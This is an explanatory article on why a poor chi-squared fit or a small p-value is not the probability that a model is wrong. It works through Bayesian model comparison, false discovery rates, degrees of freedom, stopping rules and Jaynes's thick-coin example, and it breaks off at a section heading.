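# Bayesian model evidence and chi-squared goodness of fit: why a bad fit is not the probability that a model is wrong

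## A surprising result and an improbable model are different things

Scientists check statistical models against data in two main ways. A goodness-of-fit test measures how far the data lie from the predictions of a single model. The best known, the chi-squared test, adds up the squared discrepancies, each scaled by the size of error the model allows for. Bayesian model comparison assigns a probability to each model in a list before the data arrive, then uses the data to revise those probabilities.

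A goodness-of-fit test gives a p-value, which describes how surprising the data would be if the model were true. A Bayesian comparison gives the probability that the model is true, given the data and the other models being compared. Both are numbers between 0 and 1, both tend to fall when a model fits badly, and people often confuse them. But misfit is only one of the inputs to a model's probability.

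### One measurement

Suppose a supplier sells a metal bar as weighing 100 grams, and a buyer weighs it on a balance that displays whole grams. The balance's errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 gram. "The bar weighs 100 grams and the balance errs in this way" is a model, which is a hypothesis that assigns a probability to every possible reading. The model includes the assumption about the balance as well as the weight. A looser model, in which the bar has some unknown weight w, has a parameter, which is a number the model does not fix.

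The display shows 103. Under the 100-gram model, that exact reading has a probability of about 0.006. This is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data given a model with particular parameter values. It is usually written P(D|M), where D is the data, M is the model and the bar means "given".

The p-value is the probability, if the model is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Here, that means a reading at least as far from 100 as the buyer's, so 103 or more, or 97 or less, and the p-value is about 0.012. Many researchers reject a model when the p-value is 0.05 or lower, and by that convention the buyer would reject this one.

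The p-value differs from the likelihood because it includes readings that never appeared on the display. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (Saint-Mont, 2018) shows how much this can matter, using two models that both give the observed result a probability of 0.02. Under the first, more extreme results have a total probability of 0.01, so the p-value is 0.03 and the analyst rejects the model. Under the second, they have a total probability of 0.40, so the p-value is 0.42 and nobody would reject it. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys complained in 1939 that a hypothesis could be rejected because "it has failed to predict observable results that have not occurred". Ronald Fisher, who did most to spread significance tests, conceded that counting these unobserved results was hard to defend except as an approximation. He had little choice but to count them, because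 when there is only one hypothesis and nothing to compare it with, the tail probability is the one measure that stays the same when the analyst changes the scale of the test statistic, for example from grams to their logarithm.

### From the data to the model

Neither 0.006 nor 0.012 is the probability that the bar weighs 100 grams. To get that, the buyer needs a prior, which is a probability for the model before seeing the data. The posterior is the same probability after taking the data into account. Bayes' theorem connects them, and it takes one line to derive. The probability that the model is true and the data occur is P(D|M)P(M), and it is also P(M|D)P(D). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(D) gives

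P(M|D) = P(D|M) P(M) / P(D)

The denominator is the overall probability of the data across all the models under consideration, each weighted by its prior:

P(D) = P(D|M1) P(M1) + P(D|M2) P(M2) + …

(If a model has adjustable parameters, its P(D|M) is an average over their possible values.)

Suppose the supplier also makes a 104-gram bar, and the only thing that can go wrong is a mix-up between the two. A reading of 103 has a probability of about 0.24 under the 104-gram model, roughly 40 times its probability under the 100-gram model. The p-value is 0.012 however often the warehouse mixes up the bars, but the posterior probability that the buyer has a 100-gram bar depends on how often that happens. It is 96% if the warehouse sends out the wrong bar once in 1,000 orders, and 2.4% if it keeps both kinds in one bin in equal numbers.

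Reading a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that the model is true confuses P(D|M), or a closely related tail probability, with P(M|D). The guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists this misreading as a common error. It explains that an analyst calculates the p-value by assuming the hypothesis is true, so the p-value cannot also be the probability that the hypothesis is true. *P-values*, an article on how widespread the confusion is, cites a survey of medical residents in which 88% expressed fair to complete confidence that they understood p-values, but every one of them picked a wrong interpretation.

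In 2016 the American Statistical Association (ASA) took a position on a specific matter of statistical practice for the first time. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar write that a small p-value indicates that the data and the model are incompatible, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold. They may not hold for the buyer, whose bar could be good and balance faulty. A p-value does not measure the probability that the hypothesis under study is true, the probability that random chance alone produced the data, the size of an effect, or the importance of a result. Taken by itself, a p-value near 0.05 offers only weak evidence against a hypothesis. A large one is no evidence in its favour, since many other hypotheses may fit just as well.

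None of this makes the p-value a bad statistic. A later task force, convened by the president of the American Statistical Association in 2019, defended it as a valid measure that researchers should keep. The *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* includes the condition "properly applied and interpreted", and reading a p-value as the probability of a model does not meet that condition.

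### A thousand models

Counting shows the gap between the two probabilities. In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, David Colquhoun (2014) imagines testing 1,000 candidate drugs. In each test, the model is that the drug does nothing. Suppose this is true of 900 drugs and false of the other 100. A test at the 5% level rejects 5% of true models, which is 45 of the 900. If the tests have 80% power, they reject 80% of false models, which is 80 of the 100. Of the 125 rejected models, 45, or 36%, are true.

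Of the 1,000 models tested, 900 were true, and the test rejected 45 of those, or 5%. It rejected 125 models in total, so a rejected model has a 36% chance (45/125) of being true.

Changing the share of true models changes the answer drastically, with the 5% level and the 80% power held fixed:

| True models among 1,000 | True models rejected (on average) | False models rejected (on average) | Share of rejected models that are true |
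|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 49.5 | 8 | 86% |
| 900 | 45 | 80 | 36% |
| 500 | 25 | 400 | 6% |
| 100 | 5 | 720 | 0.7% |

Colquhoun's example of homeopathic remedies is the extreme case. The pills are identical to the placebo, so all 1,000 models are true and every rejection is a mistake.

The share of rejections that are mistaken also depends on power. With 900 true models and a power of 50%, nearly half of the rejections are mistaken; at 20% power, about 70% are. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) treats the reliability of a published finding as dependent on power and on the ratio of real to absent relationships in a field. *A fuzzy take on the logical issues of statistical hypothesis testing* (2021) makes the general point that finding the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence requires two further quantities, the hypothesis's prior and the probability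 of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. Neither can be derived from the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

The table covers all results with p-values below 0.05, including those far below it, but a researcher usually has one particular p-value. Colquhoun therefore simulated 100,000 experiments in which the drug did nothing and 100,000 in which it worked, and kept only those with p-values between 0.045 and 0.05. He found 511 in the first batch and 1,424 in the second. So even if half of all drugs work, 26% of these barely significant results come from drugs that do nothing. That share rises to 76% if only a tenth of drugs work.

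In *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, Loiselle and Ramchandra objected to the prior, which assumed that biomedical scientists guess right only 10% of the time. If scientists' hypotheses are correct at least 55% of the time, fewer than 5% of rejections are mistaken, which is what people suppose the customary threshold ensures. Colquhoun's *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)* focused on a single result with p = 0.047, for which he put the risk of error at 26% or more under reasonable assumptions. The two sides disagree about how often researchers test true hypotheses, but neither treats the p-value itself as the risk of error.

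A more basic objection is that a model is either true or false and so has no probability at all. *The posterior probability of a null hypothesis given a statistically significant result* (2019) acknowledges that, on the classical view of testing, "the probability that the null hypothesis is true" is strictly meaningless. Colquhoun has some sympathy with this view, and remarks that the solar system cannot be 95% heliocentric. He thinks the difficulty disappears for a long series of drugs, because the share that work is a frequency that someone could in principle measure. For a one-off scientific theory no such series exists, so the prior has to express a degree of belief. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can decline to give models probabilities, but they still can't read a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that the model is true, since on the strict view no such chance exists.

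The table also shows why the calculation should include misfit. Rejection lowers the share of true models in every row, from 99% to 86%, from 90% to 36%, and from 50% to 6%, because a false model is more likely to fail the test than a true one. *The Heuristic Value of p in Inductive Statistical Inference* similarly finds, by simulation, that the p-value predicts the posterior probability of a hypothesis to a degree that is "neither trivial nor perfect".

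### Why a model needs rivals

All these calculations needed an alternative to the model, such as a 104-gram bar or a drug that works often enough to give 80% power. Without an alternative, Bayes' theorem can't give a model an informative posterior probability. If only one model is considered, its prior is 1 and P(D) equals P(D|M), so its posterior is 1 however badly it fits, unless the data are impossible under it.

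Data can be very improbable under a model without counting against it. If a theory rules out an observation and the observation occurs, the theory is false. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, argues that this rule has no counterpart for theories that merely make the observation improbable. Drawing the seven of hearts from a well-shuffled deck has a probability of 1 in 52, but nobody who draws it concludes that the deck is probably rigged. Probabilities become far smaller in large data sets. Suppose a fair roulette wheel, with a 1 in 38 chance of double-zero on each spin, is spun 3,800 times and double-zero comes up exactly 100 times, which is the expected number. If we record only whether each spin was double-zero, the probability of that exact sequence is below 1 in 10^200.

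Improbable data can even support a model. Sober borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall, in which someone draws a white ball from an urn. Under the hypothesis being tested, 2% of the urn's balls are white, so the draw was unlikely. But the only other urn the ball could have come from has 0.0001% white balls. If the two urns were equally probable beforehand, the draw raises the probability of the 2% urn from 50% to 99.995%.

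The rival also has to be specific. The review *Bayesian Model Comparison*, written for cosmologists, uses the example of Neptune, which was discovered in 1846 within one degree of the position astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory of gravity. The discovery strongly supported Newton's theory over many rivals, but not over Einstein's, because both theories make the same prediction here. "Newton's theory is false" can't serve as a rival, because it assigns no probability to finding a planet in any particular place. This requirement is awkward for anyone who suspects that the true model is missing from the list.

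Some classical statisticians have also argued that rejecting a hypothesis requires an alternative. Saint-Mont quotes Egon Pearson, a founder of the classical theory of testing, who wrote in 1938 that the only valid reason to reject a hypothesis is that some alternative gives the observed events a higher probability. William Gosset, who invented the t-test, had written much the same to Pearson in 1926.

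Still, Fisher's argument has some force when the p-value is very small. He held that either an exceptionally rare chance has then occurred or the theory is not true. The course notes of KIPAC, an astrophysics institute at Stanford University, give the reply "Unlikely things happen!" but concede that it starts to sound a little absurd once the p-value is around 10^-10. The earliest recorded significance test has a far smaller p-value. In 1710 John Arbuthnot found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 successive years. If either sex was equally likely to lead in any year, the probability of this was 1 in 2^82, or about 1 in 5 million billion billion, and Arbuthnot concluded that something other than chance was at work.

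Hardly anyone would disagree with him, but the tiny probability cannot be the whole reason. If boy years and girl years are equally likely, every exact sequence of 82 years has that same probability, including any patternless mixture of the two. The unbroken run stands out because an obvious rival hypothesis, that each birth is slightly more likely to be a boy, makes it close to certain when there are enough births each year. A defender of Fisher would answer that the proper statistic is the number of boy years, and that 82 out of 82 is as extreme as a result can be. That is fair, but anyone who chooses to count boy years already suspects that one sex has a steady advantage, which is a rough form of the rival hypothesis.

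## What a chi-squared test calculates

Arbuthnot chose his statistic to test a specific suspicion. Analysts with no particular fault in mind can use the chi-squared statistic, χ², which combines the misfit at every data point into one number. In 1900 Karl Pearson, the father of Egon Pearson, worked out how this number varies from sample to sample when the model is true. Analysts use that distribution to convert χ² into a p-value.

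### Counting plants

Pearson's form of the test is for counts. Fisher applied it in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) to 560 primula plants bred from a cross. In his model, the plants inherit two genes independently, one affecting the leaves and the other the eye of the flower, and all four types of offspring survive equally well. The model predicts the four types in the ratio 9:3:3:1.

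| Type | Observed | Expected | Difference | Difference² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat leaves, commoner eye | 328 | 315 | +13 | 0.54 |
| Flat leaves, rarer eye | 122 | 105 | +17 | 2.75 |
| Crimped leaves, commoner eye | 77 | 105 | −28 | 7.47 |
| Crimped leaves, rarer eye | 33 | 35 | −2 | 0.11 |

The statistic is the total of the last column, 10.87:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

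Dividing each squared difference by the expected count puts the differences on a common scale. If a model predicts 105 plants in a class, chance alone gives the count a variance of about 105, or a standard deviation of about 10. A shortfall of 28 is therefore large, though it would be trivial in a class with an expected count of 10,000.

The next step is to find the number of differences that can vary independently, called the degrees of freedom and written ν. Here ν is 3 because the four counts must add up to 560, so any three determine the fourth.

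If the model is true, χ² behaves approximately like the sum of ν squared numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square of one such number has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Means and variances of independent quantities add, so χ² has a mean of ν, a variance of 2ν and a standard deviation of √(2ν). This is why analysts expect a value near the number of degrees of freedom. The full distribution has the density

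f(x) = x^(ν/2 − 1) e^(−x/2) / (2^(ν/2) Γ(ν/2))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The curve is lopsided, with a long right tail, and approaches the normal shape as ν grows.

With 3 degrees of freedom, a true model gives a χ² of about 3, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The p-value is 0.012, the area under the χ² curve to the right of the observed value, 10.87. Fisher set a conventional threshold of 0.05 and called the deviation clearly significant.

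He then tried a looser model, in which crimped plants survive less well by an amount estimated from the data. The expected counts become 337.5, 112.5, 82.5 and 27.5, and χ² drops to 2.5. These counts must match the observed totals of flat and crimped plants as well as the grand total, so ν drops to 2, and the p-value rises to 0.28. The original model was wrong about the ratio of flat to crimped leaves, but the test does not reject the independence of the two genes.

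Before Fisher, analysts took ν to be one less than the number of classes, regardless of how many parameters they had fitted. Under that rule, any extra parameter made a model look better, because fitting it lowers χ². Subtracting one degree of freedom for each fitted parameter removes this bias. The test remains approximate for small counts, and Fisher advised merging classes until each has an expected count of at least 5.

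### Measurements with known errors

For measurements, the expected variance comes from the accuracy of the instrument. If the model predicts fᵢ for measurement yᵢ, and the error has a standard deviation of σᵢ, then

χ² = Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² / σᵢ²

The differences yᵢ − fᵢ are the residuals. The formula assumes that the errors are normal and independent. If they are correlated, a covariance matrix replaces the separate variances σᵢ².

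Suppose the buyer from the previous section gets a balance with a finer display, whose errors still have a standard deviation of 1 gram, and weighs the supposed 100-gram bar four times. The readings are 101.5, 100.3, 102.3 and 101.1. The residuals are 1.5, 0.3, 2.3 and 1.1, and their squares add up to 8.84. The buyer has fitted no parameters, so ν is 4 and the p-value is 0.065.

If the weight is a parameter w, χ² is smallest when w equals the average reading, 101.3 grams. The residuals from 101.3 must add up to zero, so only three of them can vary independently. χ² is now 2.08 with 3 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.56.

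When the errors are normal with known standard deviations, the likelihood is proportional to e^(−χ²/2), so the parameter value that minimizes χ² also makes the data most probable. Here the readings are about 29 times as probable if the bar weighs 101.3 grams as if it weighs 100, since e^((8.84 − 2.08)/2) ≈ 29. This ratio uses the same sums of squares as the two p-values, but it compares two weights, while each p-value compares the readings with data that a single model might produce.

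### Dividing by the degrees of freedom

Scientists often report the reduced chi-squared, χ²/ν. As a rule of thumb, a value near 1 indicates a good fit, a larger value indicates a bad fit, and a smaller value indicates a model so flexible that it has fitted the noise. Andrae, Schulze-Hartung and Melchior (2010) fault this rule in *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared* because ν is often unknown and noise in the data makes the ratio more uncertain than people realise.

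The degrees of freedom are usually counted as the number of data points minus the number of fitted parameters. This count holds for linear models, which add up fixed functions multiplied by adjustable coefficients, provided that no parameter's effect on the predictions can be reproduced by changing the others. For example, a model that predicts the constant θ₁ + θ₂ has two parameters but uses up only one degree of freedom, because the prediction depends only on their sum.

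Nonlinear models can be far more flexible than their parameter count suggests. The curve A cos(Bx + C) has three parameters, so the usual count for 100 points is 97 degrees of freedom. But if B has no upper limit, the curve can oscillate fast enough to pass through practically any set of points, at least when they are irregularly spaced. χ² is then essentially zero whatever the noise, and no degrees of freedom remain. A model's flexibility can also change during a fit. If the model includes a second wave and the fit reduces its amplitude to zero, that wave's frequency and phase no longer affect the curve.

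Andrae and colleagues conclude that nobody should use reduced chi-squared for nonlinear models, which is stricter than most practice. Many nonlinear models are nearly linear close to the best fit, and the usual count of degrees of freedom is then a fair approximation. But they argue that an analyst has no general way to know how good the approximation is or needs to be. An analyst can get around this problem by simulating many data sets from the fitted model, refitting each one, and seeing how χ² varies.

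The noise affects linear models too. The standard deviation of χ²/ν is √(2/ν), which is 0.045 for 1,000 data points and no fitted parameters. Three standard deviations either side of the expected value of 1 gives a range of about 0.865 to 1.135, and even the true model with its true parameter values can fall anywhere in it. Andrae and colleagues say that analysts cannot reliably tell models apart within this range.

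Two models fitted to the same data share most of the noise, so the difference between their χ² values can be significant even when each model's reduced χ² is consistent with 1. Suppose that, with about 1,000 degrees of freedom, one model has a χ² of 1,030 and another, which adds a single parameter, has 1,010. Both values are within the range expected from noise. Kerscher and Weller (2019), in *On Model Selection in Cosmology*, describe the likelihood ratio test for such nested models, where the simpler model is the other with some parameters fixed. If the simpler model is true and the sample is large, the drop in χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter. A drop of 20 for one parameter has a p-value of about 8 in a million.

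Andrae and colleagues also give an example in which reduced chi-squared and the residuals favour different models. Another team had argued that the star GJ 581 has six planets, mainly because reduced chi-squared kept falling as they added planets to the model, from 8.4 with one to 3.5 with four and 2.5 with six. Andrae and colleagues divided the residuals by their errors and compared them with the normal distribution they should follow. The match was best with four planets (p = 0.0001) and much worse with six (p = 0.00000007). Ranking models by these p-values is questionable, since a p-value isn't the probability of a model. It is safer to conclude that the residuals rule out both models as they stand. The most likely cause was the assumption that the orbits are circular, which adding planets does not correct.

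### Results that never occurred

Other objections concern the tail area. Loredo (1990), in *From Laplace to Supernova SN 1987A*, argues at length for Bayesian methods in astrophysics. He begins his criticism of the chi-squared test with Jeffreys's complaint that the p-value counts results that have not occurred.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher who defends significance tests on the blog Error Statistics, replied in *Sir Harold Jeffreys’ (tail area) one-liner* (2015) that counting the tail makes a model harder to reject. An analyst can reject the model only if the observed result and all more extreme results are together improbable. If only the observed result had to be improbable, an analyst could reject nearly any model, because even an unremarkable result can be very improbable, like the run of roulette spins in the previous section.

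This answers the complaint as Jeffreys worded it, but Bayesians don't judge a model by the probability of its data alone either. Both sides need to compare that probability with something. Bayes' theorem compares it with the probability of the same data under other models, while the p-value compares it with the probabilities of other data under the same model.

Loredo adds that the analyst calculates the p-value by assuming the model, so rejecting the model means rejecting the calculation too. This objection is weak, because a proof by contradiction also rejects the assumption it starts from and is still valid. The p-value differs from such a proof because a small p-value is improbable under the model but still possible.

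Fisher read a small p-value as evidence against the model in hand. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the classical theory of testing, used the tail area as the error rate of a decision rule. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they wrote that no test based on probability can by itself give valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis is true or false. They looked instead for rules of behaviour which ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". With 4 degrees of freedom, one such rule is to reject a model whenever χ² exceeds 9.49, which happens 5% of the time when the model is true. The tail area beyond 9.49 is this error rate, so it has to include every result that would trigger a rejection.

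In the preface to *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys wondered whether people who reject a hypothesis think they are saying anything about it. On a strict reading of Neyman and Pearson, they are not, or not about that hypothesis alone. This answers the complaint about unobserved results, but the reported error rate then doesn't reflect how far the data lie from the prediction. *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?* (Berger, 2003) compares two data sets whose averages lie 2.3 and 2.9 standard errors from the predicted value. Fisher would report p-values of 0.021 and 0.0037. Neyman, having chosen a 5% error rate beforehand, would report 5% both times. Fisher and Jeffreys both thought it unscientific to ignore the difference, and a scientist with one data set and no plans for a long run of tests is likely to agree.

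### When to stop observing

The p-value depends on results that might have occurred, so it also depends on how the researcher planned to collect the data. Loredo illustrates this with an example in which a theorist predicts that a tenth of the stars in a cluster are of type A, and an observer finds 5 A stars among 96.

The theorist assumes that the observer set out to examine 96 stars. The expected numbers are 9.6 A stars and 86.4 others, so χ² is 4.6²/9.6 + 4.6²/86.4 = 2.45. With one degree of freedom the p-value is 0.12, so the theorist does not reject the prediction.

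In fact, the observer had planned to stop at the fifth A star. Under this plan, the total number of stars varies, with expected value 5/0.1 = 50 and variance 5 × 0.9/0.1² = 450. The observer's χ² is (96 − 50)²/450 = 4.70 and the p-value is 0.03, so the prediction fails at the 5% level.

Part of this gap comes from approximation, because the number of stars needed to find five of type A has a very lopsided distribution. The exact probability of 5 or fewer A stars among 96 is 0.073, and that of needing 96 or more stars to find five is 0.033. The plan therefore still changes the tail area, but by a factor of about two rather than the factor of four in Loredo's figures.

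If a is the true share of A stars, the probability of the data is proportional to a⁵(1 − a)⁹¹ whether the observer meant to stop at 96 stars or at five A stars. Under either plan, a rival theory with a share of 0.05 makes the data 4.3 times as probable as the theorist's 0.1 does, and a Bayesian who starts with the same priors reaches the same posterior. The likelihood principle is the general rule that all the evidence in the data about a model's parameters lies in the likelihoods.

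Loredo finds it absurd that the observer's plans should matter, because the analysis might then have to include the probability of bad weather ending the observing run early, even if the nights turned out clear. Mayo replies in a post on Error Statistics (2025) that it would not. A test has to account for the procedure the researcher followed, but not for what a different researcher, or the same one with another grant, might have done. Defenders of testing can also treat a sample size set by outside chance as fixed. Berger gives the example of a laboratory whose sample size depends on whether an employee is at home sick, and virtually everyone would use the size that resulted. Weather unrelated to the stars can be treated the same way.

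For plans that depend on the data, Mayo has a much stronger example than the star count. Suppose a researcher tests a true model repeatedly as the data come in, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. With ten equally spaced tests, the researcher rejects the true model about 19% of the time. With no limit on the number of tests, the researcher is certain to reject it eventually. In *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), Mayo argues that the stopping rule changes what the test can detect, so it is a mistake to treat this as a matter of the researcher's "intentions". Researchers can correct for this by counting all the planned tests when they calculate the error rate, as is done in medical trials with interim analyses.

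She also argues that Bayesians can have the same problem. The statistician Peter Armitage pointed out in 1962 that if a Bayesian spreads the prior evenly over all values of an unknown mean, a result two standard errors from zero puts zero at the edge of the 95% posterior interval. A researcher who keeps sampling until this happens is certain to get an interval that excludes zero, even when zero is the true value.

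The outcome is different when the Bayesian compares definite models. Suppose one model is true, and after each observation the researcher divides the probability of the data so far under a rival model by their probability under the true one. This ratio has an average of 1 at every stage, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the researcher keeps going. Armitage's Bayesian gets into trouble by suspecting that zero may be exactly right while treating it as one value in a continuum, with no prior probability of its own.

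A researcher who samples until p < 0.05 will eventually reject a true model, but may never find strong evidence for a definite rival. Mayo is right that the p-value needs correcting in this case. It doesn't follow that the likelihoods need correcting too, unless one already holds that evidence depends on error rates. The philosopher of science Andrew Backe accepts that the stopping rule doesn't affect the Bayesian analysis once the data are in, but argues that researchers of either school should consider it beforehand, because it affects how reliable an experiment is likely to be.

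### Fits that are too good

Loredo also argues that p-values can rank results in the wrong order. With 25 degrees of freedom, a χ² of 16 has a p-value of 0.915, and a χ² of 27 has a p-value of 0.356. If the model is true, a value around 16 is 40% less probable than one around 27, because the distribution peaks at 23. Many astronomers would nevertheless call the χ² of 16 the better fit.

The arithmetic is correct, but the criticism applies to the belief that a higher p-value means a better verified hypothesis, which Fisher had called a fallacy in 1925. He wrote that a value above 0.999 disproves the hypothesis as definitely as a value of 0.001, though values that high usually turn out to come from inaccurate formulas. Neither of Loredo's values is alarming, since one is about 1.3 standard deviations below the mean and the other about 0.3 above it.

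A very small χ² needs a different explanation from a large one, because a wrong prediction usually makes χ² larger. χ² is very small when the data lie closer to the model than the stated errors would lead us to expect, which can happen because those errors are overstated. If the real errors are 80% of their stated size, χ² for 25 degrees of freedom averages 0.8² × 25 = 16 instead of 25.

The astronomers' preference for 16 is also correct in one common situation. If the two values belong to two models of the same data, with the same known errors, the model with a χ² of 16 makes the data e^(11/2), or about 245, times as probable as the other does. Loredo is discussing a different question, which is how probable different values of χ² are under one true model. Analysts can easily confuse the two because both are about which χ² is "more probable".

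### Faults the total cannot show

χ² does not depend on the order of the data. Suppose a model with no fitted parameters predicts 20 measurements made one after another, and every residual is one standard deviation in size, ten of them positive and ten negative. χ² is then 20 with 20 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.46. These values are the same whether the signs are mixed or the first ten are positive and the last ten negative, which would suggest a drift that the model leaves out. Only two of the 184,756 possible arrangements of ten positive and ten negative signs keep each sign in a single block.

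Loredo concludes that no test is free of alternative hypotheses. Anyone who chooses a test statistic is choosing which faults in a model to look for, and choosing chi-squared means looking for faults that don't depend on the order of the residuals.

The choice of test changes the p-value for the buyer's four weighings. All four readings were above 100 grams, but the chi-squared test gave a p-value of 0.065. A buyer who suspected from the start that the bar had the wrong weight would have tested the average instead. The average is 1.3 grams above 100, with a standard error of 0.5 grams, which gives a p-value of 0.009. The chi-squared test is less sensitive to a wrong weight because it also responds to three other ways in which four readings can disagree with a prediction.

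Neyman and Pearson measured this sensitivity by a test's power, its chance of rejecting a false model. The power of the buyer's two tests, at the 5% level, depends on what is wrong:

| What is wrong | Power of the chi-squared test | Power of a test of the average |
|---|---|---|
| The bar weighs 101.3 grams | 52% | 74% |
| The balance's errors are twice as large as stated | 67% | 33% |

Neither test is better in general, and no one can fill in such a table without specifying the faults. This is why Neyman's *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956) argues that a purely probabilistic theory of tests requires alternative hypotheses and the probabilities of both kinds of error, rejecting a true model and keeping a false one. Kerscher and Weller agree, noting that a goodness-of-fit p-value doesn't measure how often the test would keep a false model. Neyman's side of the classical school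 had therefore already made Loredo's objection.

Berger reports that Fisher objected that power depends on parameters that are usually unknown, and that he criticised Neyman's theory for needing an alternative at all. He had a practical point, because an analyst often learns what the alternative is only by finding that something doesn't fit. Fisher describes such a case, in which 16 families of primula plants should each have contained eight types in equal numbers. The total χ² was 151.78 with 112 degrees of freedom, which is too large to put down to chance, but the total did not show the cause. He then split it into seven parts: three for the inheritance of single genes, three for links between pairs of genes, and a remainder with no simple biological meaning. Only one part, for a single gene, was clearly too large, and the pattern suggested that a lethal gene lay close to that gene.

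## Comparing models that make definite predictions

Fisher had to search the misfit itself for a clue to the lethal gene. A scientist who already has a rival model in mind can compare the two directly. The simplest case is a pair of models with no free parameters, so that each assigns a definite probability to every possible result. Write Bayes' theorem for each model and divide one equation by the other. P(D) appears in both, so it cancels:

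P(M1|D) / P(M2|D) = [P(M1) / P(M2)] × [P(D|M1) / P(D|M2)]

The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For the buyer whose balance showed 103 grams, the prior odds were 999 to 1 in favour of the 100-gram bar. That reading is about 40 times as likely if the bar weighs 104 grams, so we divide the prior odds by 40. This gives posterior odds of about 25 to 1 in favour of the 100-gram bar, which is the 96% probability found earlier.

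P(D|M) is the model's marginal likelihood, which physicists and astronomers often call the evidence and write as Z. If the model has no parameters to average over, this is the likelihood, so two people with different prior odds will agree on the factor by which the data should change those odds.

### The thick coin

The physicist E. T. Jaynes devised an example in which chi-squared and the likelihood ratio favour different models ("Repetitive experiments", in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, 2003). *Hypothesis testing without Alternatives* (Schiffels, 2017) works through the calculation. Someone tosses a thick coin 29 times and gets 14 heads, 14 tails and 1 landing on the edge. Ms A has seen the coin, and gives heads and tails a probability of 0.499 each and the edge 0.002. Mr B has never seen a coin and knows only that there are three possible outcomes, so he gives each a probability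 of 1/3.

The 29 results could have come in 29!/(14! 14! 1!) different orders, or about 1.16 billion. Multiplying this by the probability of any one order gives the likelihoods:

P(D|A) = 1.16 billion × 0.499²⁸ × 0.002 ≈ 0.0082

P(D|B) = 1.16 billion × (1/3)²⁹ ≈ 0.000017

The data are about 480 times as probable under model A as under the other model. If the two models were equally probable beforehand, A now has a probability of 99.8%.

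Chi-squared ranks them the other way round:

| Outcome | Observed | Expected under A | Contribution to χ² | Expected under B | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 14 | 14.471 | 0.015 | 9.667 | 1.943 |
| Tails | 14 | 14.471 | 0.015 | 9.667 | 1.943 |
| Edge | 1 | 0.058 | 15.299 | 9.667 | 7.770 |
| Total | 29 | 29 | 15.33 | 29 | 11.66 |

With 2 degrees of freedom, the p-values are 0.0005 for A and 0.003 for B. An analyst who judged the models by these p-values alone would reject both, and A more firmly.

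Nearly all of A's χ² comes from a single toss. The squared difference between 1 and 0.058 is only 0.89, but the formula divides it by 0.058. *Why pseudoscientists like the chi-square test (and why it shouldn't be taught)* (2010), a blog post on the same example, calculates that if that toss had come up heads, A's χ² would have been 0.093 and B's 14.55.

The edge landing also lowers the likelihood of A, since it is 167 times as probable under B. But each of the other 28 tosses is 1.497 times as probable under A, and 1.497²⁸ is about 80,600. Dividing by 167 leaves the factor of 480. The likelihood ratio includes the edge landing at its probability under each model, and the combined weak evidence from the other 28 tosses outweighs it.

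### Jaynes's alternative to chi-squared

Jaynes proposed a different measure of fit, ψ (psi). If nᵢ is the observed count of an outcome and eᵢ the expected count, then

ψ = 10 Σ nᵢ log₁₀(nᵢ / eᵢ)

ψ compares a model's likelihood with that of the best-fitting possible model, whose probabilities are the observed frequencies (here 14/29, 14/29 and 1/29). It is measured in decibels, and every 10 decibels is a factor of 10 in likelihood. ψ is 8.34 for A and 35.19 for B. The best-fitting model cancels out when we subtract the two values, so the difference of 26.85 decibels is the same factor of 480.

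A's 8.34 decibels mean that no model with independent tosses and fixed probabilities can make these data more than 6.8 times as probable as A does. For B, the limit is about 3,300 times. Schiffels turns these limits into posterior probabilities by giving the best-fitting model the same prior as the model under test. That gives A a probability of 0.13 and B one of 0.0003 (he prints 0.23 and 0.0006 because of a slip in the likelihood of the best-fitting model). These figures are better read as lower limits on each model's posterior probability against a rival of this kind that was no more probable at the start. They are hard to accept as real posteriors, because the best-fitting model takes its probabilities from the data and nobody would have given it half the prior beforehand. The rivals have to be restricted in some way because, as Jaynes points out, a "sure-thing" hypothesis, under which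 the tosses had to come out exactly as they did, would make the data more probable than any other model does.

Classical statisticians use ψ in different units. Their log-likelihood-ratio statistic, G², is 2 Σ nᵢ ln(nᵢ / eᵢ), and ψ is 2.17 times G². A classical analyst could therefore accept the coin example as an argument against Pearson's formula.

Pearson's formula is an approximation to G². If we write each observed count as eᵢ + dᵢ and expand the logarithm to second order, we get Σ dᵢ²/eᵢ, which is χ². The approximation is good when each difference is small compared with the expected count, but for the thick coin's edge the difference is 16 times the expected count. From the figures in *Relative Entropy and Statistics* (2008), 70 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin would give a χ² of 16 and a G² of 16.5, while 100 heads would give 100 and 139. Jaynes accepted that the two measures agree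 in ordinary cases, writing in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section on claims of extrasensory perception, that they amount to the same thing "within one or two standard deviations of the peak".

### Calculating the p-value exactly

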